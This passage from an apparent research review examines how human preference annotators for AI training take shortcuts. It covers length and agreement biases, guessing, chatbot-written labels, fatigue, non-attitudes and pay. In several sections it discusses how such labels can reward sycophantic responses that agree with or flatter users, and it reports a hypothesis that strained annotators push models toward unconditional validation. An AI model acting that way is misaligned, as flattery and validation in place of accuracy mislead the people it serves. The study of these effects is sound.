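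Sharma and colleagues also tested people on 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected the user and explained the mistake and one that agreed with the user, which the researchers had picked from 4,096 candidates to be as persuasive as possible. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. This was not strictly satisficing, because they had no internet access to look up the answer, but the experiment suggests what annotators will choose if they can check facts and don't.

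In many conversations the user is right, and the correct response is to agree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. When two responses differed in how far they agreed, people chose the one that agreed more 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. In most pairs from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, both responses agreed with the user to the same degree.

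If annotators used agreement as a shortcut without checking the user's claim, they should favour agreeable responses about as much when the claim is wrong as when it is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report how much more often annotators chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. For valid factual claims, the difference was 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 3.4, 23.4 and −2.3 points, respectively.

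Only the Chatbot Arena votes show no sign that people discount agreement with a wrong claim, though the comparison is rough because the subjects differ. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, so they may favour agreement because they believe what they wrote, even if they read carefully.

### Telling taste from shortcut

People may really want longer or better formatted answers, in which case a correlation between these features and the labels is no evidence of a shortcut. Developers sometimes ask for such choices. Wang and colleagues instructed annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference to prefer a response that was significantly clearer or better formatted if both were correct. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that users sometimes request detail and that a thorough explanation is naturally longer. Tastes may also vary. *Inverse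 Constitutional AI* compared PRISM participants born in two regions and found that one group seemed to prefer concise responses while the other often preferred more detail, although the samples had only 30 and 80 pairs.

One way to test the objection is to change the cue and keep the content the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them wordier, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list. They then collected human judgments on 100 pairs for each of the five features. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the response with more of the feature (the mean correlation was −0.12), and they chose the flattering version about half the time. Padding and flattery alone don't seem to make people prefer a response, and much of the advantage of longer responses in ordinary data probably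 comes from the extra information they contain. But when two responses have the same content, annotators don't need to check it slowly to choose between them, so the result doesn't tell us what they do when the longer response contains an error that is hard to spot.

A better test would vary the annotators' effort. Let $\Delta q$ be the true difference in quality between the longer and the shorter response, leaving length aside, and let $\Delta c$ be the difference in length. An annotator who finds only a fraction $k$ of the quality difference, and guesses the rest from length, gives the longer response a lead of

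$$k\,\Delta q + \big[\tau + (1-k)\rho\big]\,\Delta c$$

$\tau$ is the annotator's real taste for length, and $\rho$ is how much quality they infer from length when they don't check. The taste is the same at every level of effort, but the shortcut of inferring quality from length vanishes when $k = 1$ and grows as $k$ falls. The table shows how often the longer response wins if $\Delta c = 1$ and $\tau = 0.2$. The careful annotator has $k = 1$, the hurried one has $k = 0.25$, and the rows with a shortcut use $\rho = 0.6$.

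| Pair | Annotators have | Careful | Hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Taste only | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Equal quality | Taste and shortcut | 55.0% | 65.7% |
| Longer response worse ($\Delta q = -1$) | Taste only | 31.0% | 48.8% |
| Longer response worse ($\Delta q = -1$) | Taste and shortcut | 31.0% | 59.9% |

Hurried annotators more often choose a longer response that is worse, even if they don't use length as a shortcut for judging quality, because they miss some of its flaws. A rise in these mistakes is therefore not enough to show that they are using the shortcut. Pairs of equally good responses are a better test, because haste makes the longer response win more often only if annotators use the shortcut. A stable preference for length would have the same effect at any speed. The same reasoning applies to tone and formatting, and to cases where pairs are hard to judge or annotators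 are poorly motivated rather than hurried.

*Feedback Forensics* comes closest to this comparison, using MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same 10,000 pairs. Verbosity scored 0.37 for the non-experts and 0.30 to 0.32 for the experts. Formatting also scored higher for the non-experts, but by a smaller margin. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb. If every pair differed in verbosity, these scores would mean that non-experts chose the more verbose response about 69% of the time and experts about 66%, so the experts share most of the preference for verbosity. But experts may take shortcuts too, and the two groups may have different tastes.

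Evidence on difficulty and motivation is less clear. The misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues varied difficulty, but one response in each pair was wrong, so people would make more mistakes on harder items even if they took no shortcuts. Annotators might check more carefully when a mistake could do the user more harm, which would weaken their preference for agreement in high-stakes conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that this preference fell from 12.5 percentage points in low-stakes conversations to 2.9 in high-stakes ones in HH-RLHF, but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena.

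Making people check for errors should weaken the shortcut. In Hosking and colleagues' study, quality scores from participants who had to look for errors followed the marked errors more closely than the other group's scores did. This may only mean that people who disliked a response both marked more errors and gave it a lower score. The same participants missed most of the factual errors in assertive responses, so telling people to check doesn't ensure that they do. Wu and Aji had crowdworkers rate different aspects of quality separately, including accuracy, and found no significant improvement in the crowdworkers' evaluations.

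None of these studies randomly assigned annotators to different time limits, rates of pay or compulsory fact checks and then measured how much they relied on length, format or confident tone. Such an experiment would need pairs of responses that experts had already assessed for quality, and evidence that annotators required to check facts had done so, such as links to the sources they used.

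## Answering without weighing the responses

Annotators who satisfice strongly don't even look at both responses, as they would have to if they were choosing by length or tone. Instead, they take one of several shortcuts that survey respondents also use.

| Shortcut | In a survey | In preference work |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Mental coin-flipping | Choosing a response at random |
| Same-side clicking | Straightlining: the same answer position for every question | Choosing the left-hand response in every pair |
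| Identical scores | The same rating for every item in a grid | The same score for accuracy, clarity and helpfulness |
| Opting out | "Don't know" or "no opinion" | "About the same" |
| Motivated misreporting | Answering "no" because "yes" brings follow-up questions | Reporting no error because the form asks for details of each one |
| Accepting a suggestion | Confirming an answer from an earlier interview | Confirming a language model's verdict |
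| Passing the task on | Having a chatbot write the answers | Having a chatbot choose a response or write the reason |

Most of the measured rates come from surveys, or from labelling tasks without paired responses.

### Guessing and repetition

A random choice between two responses looks like any other label, so researchers can't count guesses directly. They can include items with an obvious answer and count the failures. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara did this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) with crowdworkers who tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. The workers failed 11.6% of the checks. Honest disagreement, rather than guessing, could explain most of these failures, because in a trial run one or two of 15 people (7% to 13%) had disagreed with the majority on each check.

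Annotators who always click the same side avoid even the effort of varying their answers. Eckman and colleagues note that straightlining is most common in grids of survey questions that share answer options, and a long run of preference pairs resembles such a grid. If the developer randomises the order of the responses, a label from someone who always clicks left is no more informative than a coin flip. If the same model's response is always on the left, every label from that annotator favours that model.

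A good response may deserve a 4 on every criterion, so identical scores are weaker evidence of satisficing in preference work than in the 1980 General Social Survey, where almost 10% of people gave identical ratings. An annotator may also form one impression of the response and base every score on it, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of their participants. That annotator has read the response but has not judged each criterion separately, as the grid requires.

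### Ties and "don't know"

Krosnick found that "no opinion" options encourage satisficing because people can choose one instead of thinking about the question. Other survey researchers defend these options because some people really have no opinion, and forcing them to give one makes the data worse.

Annotators seem less tempted to choose "don't know". Eckman and colleagues report a 2022 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues in which fewer than 3% used that button. In another labelling study they cite, annotators marked themselves as uncertain more often for some kinds of text, and the model trained on their labels also did worse on those texts, which suggests the annotators were reporting real difficulty.

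Both findings can be right. Survey respondents can answer "don't know" to avoid the work of forming an opinion, but annotators can avoid the same work by clicking any label. Paid annotators may also worry that many "don't know" answers will look like poor work. The low rate therefore means that few annotators satisficed by answering "don't know", but it is weak evidence of how many satisficed by guessing.

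We can also learn little from it about ties. Answering "about the same" expresses a judgment, so it is easier to defend than admitting ignorance and probably more tempting. Removing the option, as NVIDIA did, may turn some lazy ties into guesses. Developers can count ties, but guesses are harder to spot because they look like preferences.

### Follow-up questions and suggested answers

In motivated misreporting, people learn which answers lead to more questions and avoid those answers. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in an annotation task with 2,784 crowdworkers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked each figure correct or incorrect. A random half of the workers also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

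As predicted, these workers rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66% in the other group. The difference disappeared in a model that controlled for the workers' characteristics. The extra work seems to have discouraged mistaken objections as well as justified ones.

A preference form creates the same incentive if, for example, annotators must explain a verdict of "much better" but not one of "slightly better". They can then save work by understating the difference, even if they pick the right response. NVIDIA's form for HelpSteer3-Preference asked for a reason whichever response the annotator preferred, so annotators could not avoid giving one by choosing the other response or changing the strength of their preference.

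In the emissions task, workers reviewing suggestions caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying the task's definitions. Workers with a favourable view of AI and automation missed more errors. Starting with three correct or three wrong suggestions did not change how much workers trusted later ones.

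That experiment didn't measure how much the suggestions changed people's answers, because every worker saw one. Schroeder and colleagues had five workers tag each of 200 excerpts, either unaided or with tags suggested by GPT-4. A majority of workers applied 40% of GPT-4's tags when unaided and 81–87% when they saw the suggestions, depending on the display. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five workers applied rose from 8% to 38% when the page highlighted the tags in advance. The number of excerpts tagged as saying that people had based their vaccine decision on data rose from 4 to 19 when workers saw the suggestions as text.

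It is less clear that these workers were saving effort. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for unaided workers, though they also had to rate the suggestions. They failed the check items no more often than unaided workers did. Many may have read the excerpt and found the suggested tag plausible because of anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first answer one sees. That is closer to weak satisficing than to accepting the tag without reading the excerpt. Anchoring could have the same effect if a developer shows annotators a model's judgment of a pair of responses, and five people who confirm that judgment don't provide five independent ones.

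### Passing the task to a chatbot

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, estimated how many people use chatbots to answer surveys. In July and August 2025, they ran a five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. They recorded copying and pasting, and flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using a chatbot.

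They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk for chatbot use. Doubling the survey's length didn't increase the rate on Prolific, where they flagged 2% of another 50 people. The samples are small, and about 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Earlier estimates fall between the rates for the two platforms. One study estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used chatbots to summarise texts, and in another study, 34% of survey participants said they had used one.

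In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 reported seeing answers generated by language models. This figure doesn't show how many answers were generated, and some researchers may have missed generated answers or mistaken human writing for them.

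These figures are for written text, but annotators give a preference label by clicking. Xu and Malkin's survey offers a hint of how chatbot users answer questions that only need a click. One multiple-choice question tested whether people had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected chatbot users did, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people had a chatbot write their long answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention.

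An annotator who worked this way would pick a response at random and then have a chatbot write a convincing reason for it. Developers who ask for reasons to make annotators think could end up with well-argued guesses. Using a chatbot this way presumably saves annotators thought, but it may not save them time. The suspected chatbot users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant.

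Developers will find it hard to tell whether annotators are letting a chatbot choose. Programs that detect machine-written text look for patterns in the writing, and a multiple-choice label contains no writing, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. Answers from the same or similar chatbots also tend to match, so annotators may agree more even as fewer of them judge for themselves. The chatbot's choice may be sensible, but it isn't the human preference the developer paid for.

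### Answers from people without an opinion

Some people give unstable answers because they have no opinion to report, however hard they try. The political scientist Philip Converse described these "non-attitudes" in 1964, after finding that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. People may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and their answers resemble guesses in the data.

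Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in scores rather than paired choices. They used PRISM's scores for chatbot responses and PluriHarms's scores for the harmfulness of prompts. They used a language model to measure how similar prompts were, and collected pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100.

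| Dataset | Candidate pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% |

Some of these differences were probably justified. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs contained the same response twice; in the rest, the person may have liked one response better. The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and by the team's criteria, four of those pairs contained one prompt that was more harmful than the other. The figure includes 106 cases in which the annotator scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher, as one would hope.

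The team also applied a stricter standard to PluriHarms, counting a pair as inconsistent only if the scores were more than 30 points apart for equivalent prompts, or more than 15 points apart in the wrong direction for the others. By that standard, 78 of the 673 pairs (11.6%) were inconsistent. The PRISM rate also depends on the choice of pairs. It was 55% in a much wider pool of nearly 44,000 pairs with similar prompts.

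In the 44 clearest cases, all from PRISM, one person gave the same response from the same model to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
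| Measurement artefact, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | A reply that repeated the prompt scored 91 and 50 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The greeting was "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues could think of no preference that would produce scores across the whole scale for such a reply, so they called it a non-attitude. They put all 18 cases with generic content in this category. They cite the strong link between content and category as support for their scheme, but they had used the content to choose the category. A person who satisficed, putting the slider anywhere because the greeting seemed too trivial to think about, would produce the same scores.

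These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the team selected them for being inconsistent. The team also acknowledges that it could not observe what people were thinking and that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators also judged prompts to be less harmful. To measure consistency, the team grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of that person's scores. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency leans toward permissive judgments rather than being neutral noise, so removing the less consistent annotators changes some majority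 verdicts.

The link could have more mundane explanations. Someone who scores every dangerous prompt near 100 has little room to vary within a theme and will look consistent. Guessing could also contribute, because random scores average about 50 and so lower the average for any prompt that careful people score above that. For example, two requests for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems averaged 80 and 65.

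Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain all the inconsistency, because inconsistent annotators passed the attention checks and the inconsistency varies with wording and content. Their results do rule out random clicking by most annotators. Of the annotators, 89% scored two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives within 15 points of each other. Only 58% did so for the two reactor requests, which the team considered equivalent, and one person scored them 100 and 0.

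But satisficing theory also predicts more shortcuts on harder questions, and the reactor requests are full of technical terms. The team gives no figures for the annotators who passed attention checks. The samples are also small, with 44 repeated items, seven pairs of prompts and, in *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 annotators, all based in the United States and rating English prompts. The ratings are clearly unstable in places, but these data don't show whether annotators had no opinion or didn't stop to form one.

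### Do people stand by their choices?

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty Prolific workers each judged 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page showed only the chosen response and asked for a reason. Four times per worker, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading that identified it as the worker's choice.

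Workers pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so by Wu's measure 91% went undetected. Of the 50 workers, 39 didn't object to any of their four swaps. Language models sorted the written reasons by which response they referred to, and Wu reports checking the results manually.

| Content of the reason | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen response | 9.0% |
| Matched the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
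| Matched the response swapped in | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

In about a fifth of cases, then, workers defended a response they had just rejected, using details from it. They can't have held those choices very firmly. But "undetected" is too strong a word for some of the other cases, where the worker's reason matched the original choice. Those workers evidently remembered something about that choice, and may have noticed the swap without objecting or barely looked at the new page. Altogether, 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

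The experiment doesn't show that the workers put little effort into choosing. Wu didn't vary their effort, and a careful reader can forget which of two similar replies seemed slightly better. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps, although they had no text to skim. Wu's swaps also came after the choice, so a label recorded when the worker chose would still have been correct about what the worker selected. Vague reasons such as "Good response. I like it" may reflect little effort in writing the reason rather than in making the choice.

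The workers' agreement with earlier labels is more relevant to guessing. Their choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, whereas researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time when the dataset was made. If careful workers would also match 63% of the labels and guessers 50%, about 53% of the choices would have to be guesses (0.47 × 0.63 + 0.53 × 0.50 = 0.561). This calculation assumes that guessing explains the whole gap, but Wu's pairs may have been harder, or the workers may have read them carefully and had different tastes from the original annotators.

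## Long sessions, time limits and pay

How carefully annotators choose may depend on how long they have been working, how much time they have for each pair and what they earn for it. Over a session, annotators learn the task, which should make their choices more consistent, but they also get tired or bored, which should add noise. They may also change how much weight they give to different features of a response. Most experiments on these changes come from surveys in which people repeatedly choose between two or three options, often train or car journeys.

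### The choice scale

Researchers describe consistency with a multiplier on the reward gap, called the choice scale. If $d$ is the gap between responses $A$ and $B$, and $a_t$ is the choice scale at an annotator's $t$-th comparison, then

$$P_t(A \succ B) = \sigma(a_t\, d)$$

Learning raises the scale $a_t$ and fatigue lowers it. If the scale falls from 1 to 0.5, annotators choose a response that leads by 1 only 62% of the time, down from 73%. At a scale of 0, they are equally likely to choose either response.

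A lower scale may mean that annotators judge every pair less carefully, or that they judge some pairs properly and guess on the rest. With a gap of 1, annotators choose the better response 62% of the time whether their scale has halved or they guess on 47% of pairs. The results differ on easier pairs. With a gap of 3, annotators choose the better response 82% of the time if their scale has halved, but only 74% of the time if they guess on 47% of pairs.

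Fatigue also increases the relative influence of anything that doesn't depend on quality. In the earlier example, the order effect is 0.5, and the better response leads by 1 but sits in the unfavoured position. At a scale of 1, the better response wins 62% of the time. If fatigue halves the scale and the order effect stays the same, it wins 50% of the time.

A change in the weights can reverse which response usually wins, which a falling scale can't do. Suppose $A$ is more accurate by one unit and $B$ is clearer by one unit. An annotator who gives accuracy a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 0.4 sees a gap of 0.6 and chooses $A$ 65% of the time. If the annotator stops checking facts and the weights become 0.3 and 0.7, the gap is −0.4 and the annotator chooses $A$ only 40% of the time. With the original weights, $A$ would have kept its majority at any scale above 0.

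### Do people tire of choosing?

The classic evidence for fatigue comes from Bradley and Daly's 1992 study for the Dutch railways, *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, which became a much-cited journal article in 1994. In the study, 234 people made an average of about 13 choices each between pairs of train journeys that differed in fare, travel time, number of changes and comfort. The first pair was a warm-up with an obvious answer, so Bradley and Daly set the scale at the second choice to 1.

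| Choice | Choice scale | How often a journey with a lead of 1 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1.00 | 73% |
| 5th | 0.74 | 68% |
| 10th | 0.63 | 65% |
| 12th | 0.37 | 59% |
| 15th and later | 0.24 | 56% |

The decline was uneven, with a scale of 0.59 at the 14th choice, but the trend was clear. The relative weights of the four features hardly changed. The estimated value of an hour of travel time was about 11.60 guilders whether or not the model allowed for fatigue. Bradley and Daly advised researchers to stop after about ten comparisons.

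Twenty years later, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) re-examined the question in *Not bored yet*, using five travel surveys from several countries in which people made 8 to 16 choices in random order. They found no consistent decline in scale in any survey. In one sample of 1,110 people in Atlanta, the scale rose by 23% between the first choice and the eighth. Among commuters in Sydney, it was 34% higher at the sixteenth choice than at the first, but the difference was not statistically significant.

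The one sharp drop in scale, from 1 to 0.35, occurred among Danish non-commuters between the first choice and the second, and it had nothing to do with fatigue. In the first task, these people chose the journey on the left so often that travel time had no statistically significant effect on their choices. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may simplify an unfamiliar first task by taking the first option. Their model included position, so these choices were easy to predict and the scale was high. A high scale therefore shows only that the model fits people's choices closely, which can happen when they use the same shortcut every time.

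Boredom may explain why the Dutch railway study came out so differently. Hess and colleagues point out that it built all of each person's pairs from the same nine journeys, so people may have tired of seeing them again. The stopping rule may also have contributed. The computer presented pairs until it could infer a person's full ranking of the nine journeys. If it skipped pairs whose answer it could already infer, the later pairs would mostly have been neighbours in that person's ranking, which are hard to choose between. In a model that assumes everyone has the same tastes, these choices would appear as noise. Bradley and Daly found no decline when they reran their analysis with simulated answers, but the simulation couldn't detect this problem because the simulated people all had the same tastes and saw the pairs that the computer had picked for the real people.

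Earlier studies that Hess and colleagues reviewed also disagree. Several found no change. Others found that the scale rose and then fell, turning after six choices in one study and nine in another. An experiment with 96 choices also found a rise followed by a fall. Savage and Waldman (2008) found a decline among people who answered online but not among those who answered by post. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* reports experiments in which online participants made up to 30 choices, and satisficing increased detectably but only a little.

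On balance, these surveys give little reason to expect much fatigue within the first 15 or 30 choices, but some reason to distrust the very first ones. There is no fixed number of comparisons after which quality falls.

The evidence on changing weights is harder to interpret. When Hess and colleagues fitted a separate model to each choice in the sequence, the weights varied more than changes in scale could explain. Most of this variation looked random, but there were some trends. In the Atlanta sample whose scale rose, people became more sensitive to tolls and travel time and less bothered by having to carry two more passengers. Hess and colleagues think people may have been discovering what they wanted. They also note that a growing focus on a few features could come from either learning or fatigue. An annotator might likewise give accuracy more weight after finding several invented facts,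 or less after getting tired of looking for them.

Bradley and Daly found a clearer change when people ranked many options at once. About 300 bus commuters in Stockholm ranked nine cards, each describing a bus service, from best to worst. The scale, which is lower when choices are noisier, was about a fifth to a quarter as large for the lowest ranks as for the top one. The weights people gave to the features of the service also differed between ranks. If annotators rank several responses to the same prompt, a developer should trust the order at the bottom less than the order at the top.

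### From sixteen choices to a working day

A journey in these surveys has two to six features, which people can take in at a glance. A pair in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference had about a thousand words to read, which takes roughly four minutes at an ordinary pace. Sixteen such pairs would take more than an hour, and a full day's work could exceed a hundred pairs, so even the 30-choice experiments cover only the first part of an annotator's day. Annotators also go through the learning stage once per project and may then work for weeks.

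Research on long questionnaires is closer in duration to annotation sessions. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and put its blocks of questions in random order. People answered later questions faster, wrote less on open questions and varied their ratings less within grids. Because the order was random, the topics of the later questions can't explain these changes. Faster answers alone might mean that people had learned how the questionnaire worked, but shorter and more uniform answers suggest they were saving effort.

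The announced length also affected who took part. *Surely Shorter is Better?* reports that 75% of people started the survey when they expected it to take 10 minutes, compared with 62% when they expected 30. In annotation, selection can also happen during the session, because annotators often continue until they choose to stop, as Eckman and colleagues note. If bored annotators leave early, the late labels come from people with more stamina, and an average over everyone will understate how much each person tires. But annotators who need the money may carry on when they are exhausted, which would make the average overstate it. To separate fatigue from selection, researchers have to compare each annotator's late choices with their own early ones.

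### Labelling over several weeks

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. These labels are not preference data. The students worked through seven batches between mid-March and late May. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

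Abdulmumin and colleagues also measured how many times in a row a student gave the same label. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was consistent for two of the three students. The researchers interpret this as "autopilot" labelling, the counterpart of same-side clicking.

The runs are weak evidence of this, because their length also depends on how common each label is. If tweets come in random order and an annotator gives label $i$ to a share $p_i$ of them, the expected average run is $1/(1 - \sum p_i^2)$. The final dataset was about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so someone who judged every tweet on its merits would have an average run of 1.6. With a split of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average would be 1.85. The students' runs could have grown because they used one label more often, whether from lack of effort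 or because the later tweets were different.

The fall in agreement also has competing explanations. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, but only 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students working at the same time had similar energy levels and interpreted borderline cases in the same way. The students could not see each other's labels in the software, but if they sat together they may have talked about the tweets. Near-perfect agreement would be surprising if they hadn't, since the line between negative and neutral was often unclear. Some of the later decline may therefore have happened only because they stopped working side by side. The later batches also coincided with tests and the approach of exams.

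Long sessions are an unlikely cause of the decline in agreement. At a median pace of roughly ten seconds per tweet, the job took each student about ten hours, spread over ten weeks. Waning interest or pressure from other work is a more plausible cause than exhaustion. Speed was also a poor indicator of agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most after their pace had levelled off. They spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed on than on the others.

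The judgments themselves can drift in one direction. Eckman and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jacob Beck and others in which annotators became less likely to flag tweets as hate speech or offensive language as they went on. The study's design didn't allow Beck's team to find out why. Annotators may have stopped looking for subtle insults, or learned to apply the definition more strictly. There may also have been a contrast effect, in which a very hateful tweet makes the next one seem mild.

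In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported that after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they might have otherwise. An annotator comparing chatbot responses might similarly become harder to impress after a run of excellent ones. This should matter less in a paired comparison than in a rating, because the higher standard applies to both responses, but it could still turn a "much better" into a "slightly better".

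### Does distress change what annotators prefer?

Some annotators read about abuse, violence or suicide for hours. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) reports interviews with crowdworkers about how labelling hate speech affected them. One needed to leave the computer about every 30 minutes, but on other tasks "would just keep going". Another said they might choose "non-hate speech" on days when they felt annoyed at how sensitive everyone had become. These are only a few people's accounts, and they concern hate speech labels rather than preference labels.

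Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distress may also shift preference labels in a consistent direction. They hypothesise that annotators under sustained strain come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that delay practical advice. They present an argument, five predictions and a plan for an audit, but no data to show that this happens.

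Ordinary fatigue lowers the choice scale, which leaves the odds at 50–50 when two responses are equally good. Strain would differ because it would shift annotators' taste, and that moves the odds. If a share $f$ of the labels come from annotators under strain, and strain raises their probability of choosing the more comforting response by $\delta$, the overall probability rises by $f\delta$. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 20% of the labels come from such annotators and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points. Annotators then choose the comforting response 53% of the time instead of 50%. The fitted reward gap is 0.12 instead of 0, and more labels of the same kind would not remove it.

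Annotators who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also make similar errors. If judgments within groups of $n$ people have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent people is the actual number divided by $1 + (n-1)\rho$. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and an illustrative correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so they provide as much independent information as about 48 people. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference annotators.

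The most direct prediction is that annotators will increasingly prefer validating responses as they see more disturbing content. Only developers and their contractors have the records to test this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after researchers controlled for changes in topic, guidelines and the models being compared.

Their proposed audit looks for traces in finished models instead. It would give each model 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. It would then measure, for example, how soon each reply offers validation and how often it turns to advice. The pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model. But GPT-4o rated many of the comparisons used to train Tulu 3, so the pilot can test the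 measurements but not the hypothesis about strained human annotators. A warm tone could also be the developer's deliberate choice.

Public preference datasets are of limited use for studying distress or fatigue. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that they often include timestamps, less reliably include annotator identifiers, and usually omit time on task, breaks and earlier assignments. Researchers need both a timestamp and an identifier to work out how many labels an annotator had already given that day. Abdulmumin and colleagues released a timestamp for every label, but in a sentiment dataset rather than a preference dataset.

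### Who pays for careful reading?

A piece rate, which is a fixed payment per pair, gives annotators an incentive to hurry because careful work earns less per hour. At the 60 pence per pair that Hosking and colleagues paid, someone who spent two minutes on each pair would make £18 an hour, while someone who spent six minutes and looked up the facts would make £6. The study didn't vary the pay, so it can't show that the piece rate made its participants hurry.

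A higher piece rate may not improve the labels. At £1.20 per pair, the fast worker would make £36 an hour and the careful one £12, so the extra pay from skipping the checks would double from £12 an hour to £24. Better pay might still improve the labels by attracting more capable people or making workers anxious to keep the job, but this probably depends on whether the employer can tell careful work from careless work.

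Hourly pay removes the penalty for reading slowly, but annotators still have other reasons to save effort. The students who labelled the Setswana tweets received an hourly wage, but their agreement still fell.

An employer who pays by the hour may set a time limit to control costs, and the limit directly restricts careful annotators. Suppose it is five minutes per pair and annotators read 240 words a minute. They could read a 600-word pair in half the time and spend the rest checking, but a 2,000-word pair would take more than eight minutes just to read. The least careful labels would therefore be those for the longest responses, where annotators may also be most tempted to assume that more text means more substance. Not all of these labels would be cases of satisficing, since an annotator who runs out of time hasn't chosen to skip the work, but the reward model is trained on the same poor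 label either way.

Direct evidence about the working conditions of preference annotators is limited. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite public reports of low pay, insecure contracts, heavy workloads and little psychological support across data work. They also cite reports that contractors charge AI companies far more than they pay their workers. Most of the evidence of psychological strain concerns people who moderate content or label it for safety. Contractors may move workers between safety labelling and preference comparisons, but public sources don't show how often this happens or whether it affects the labels.

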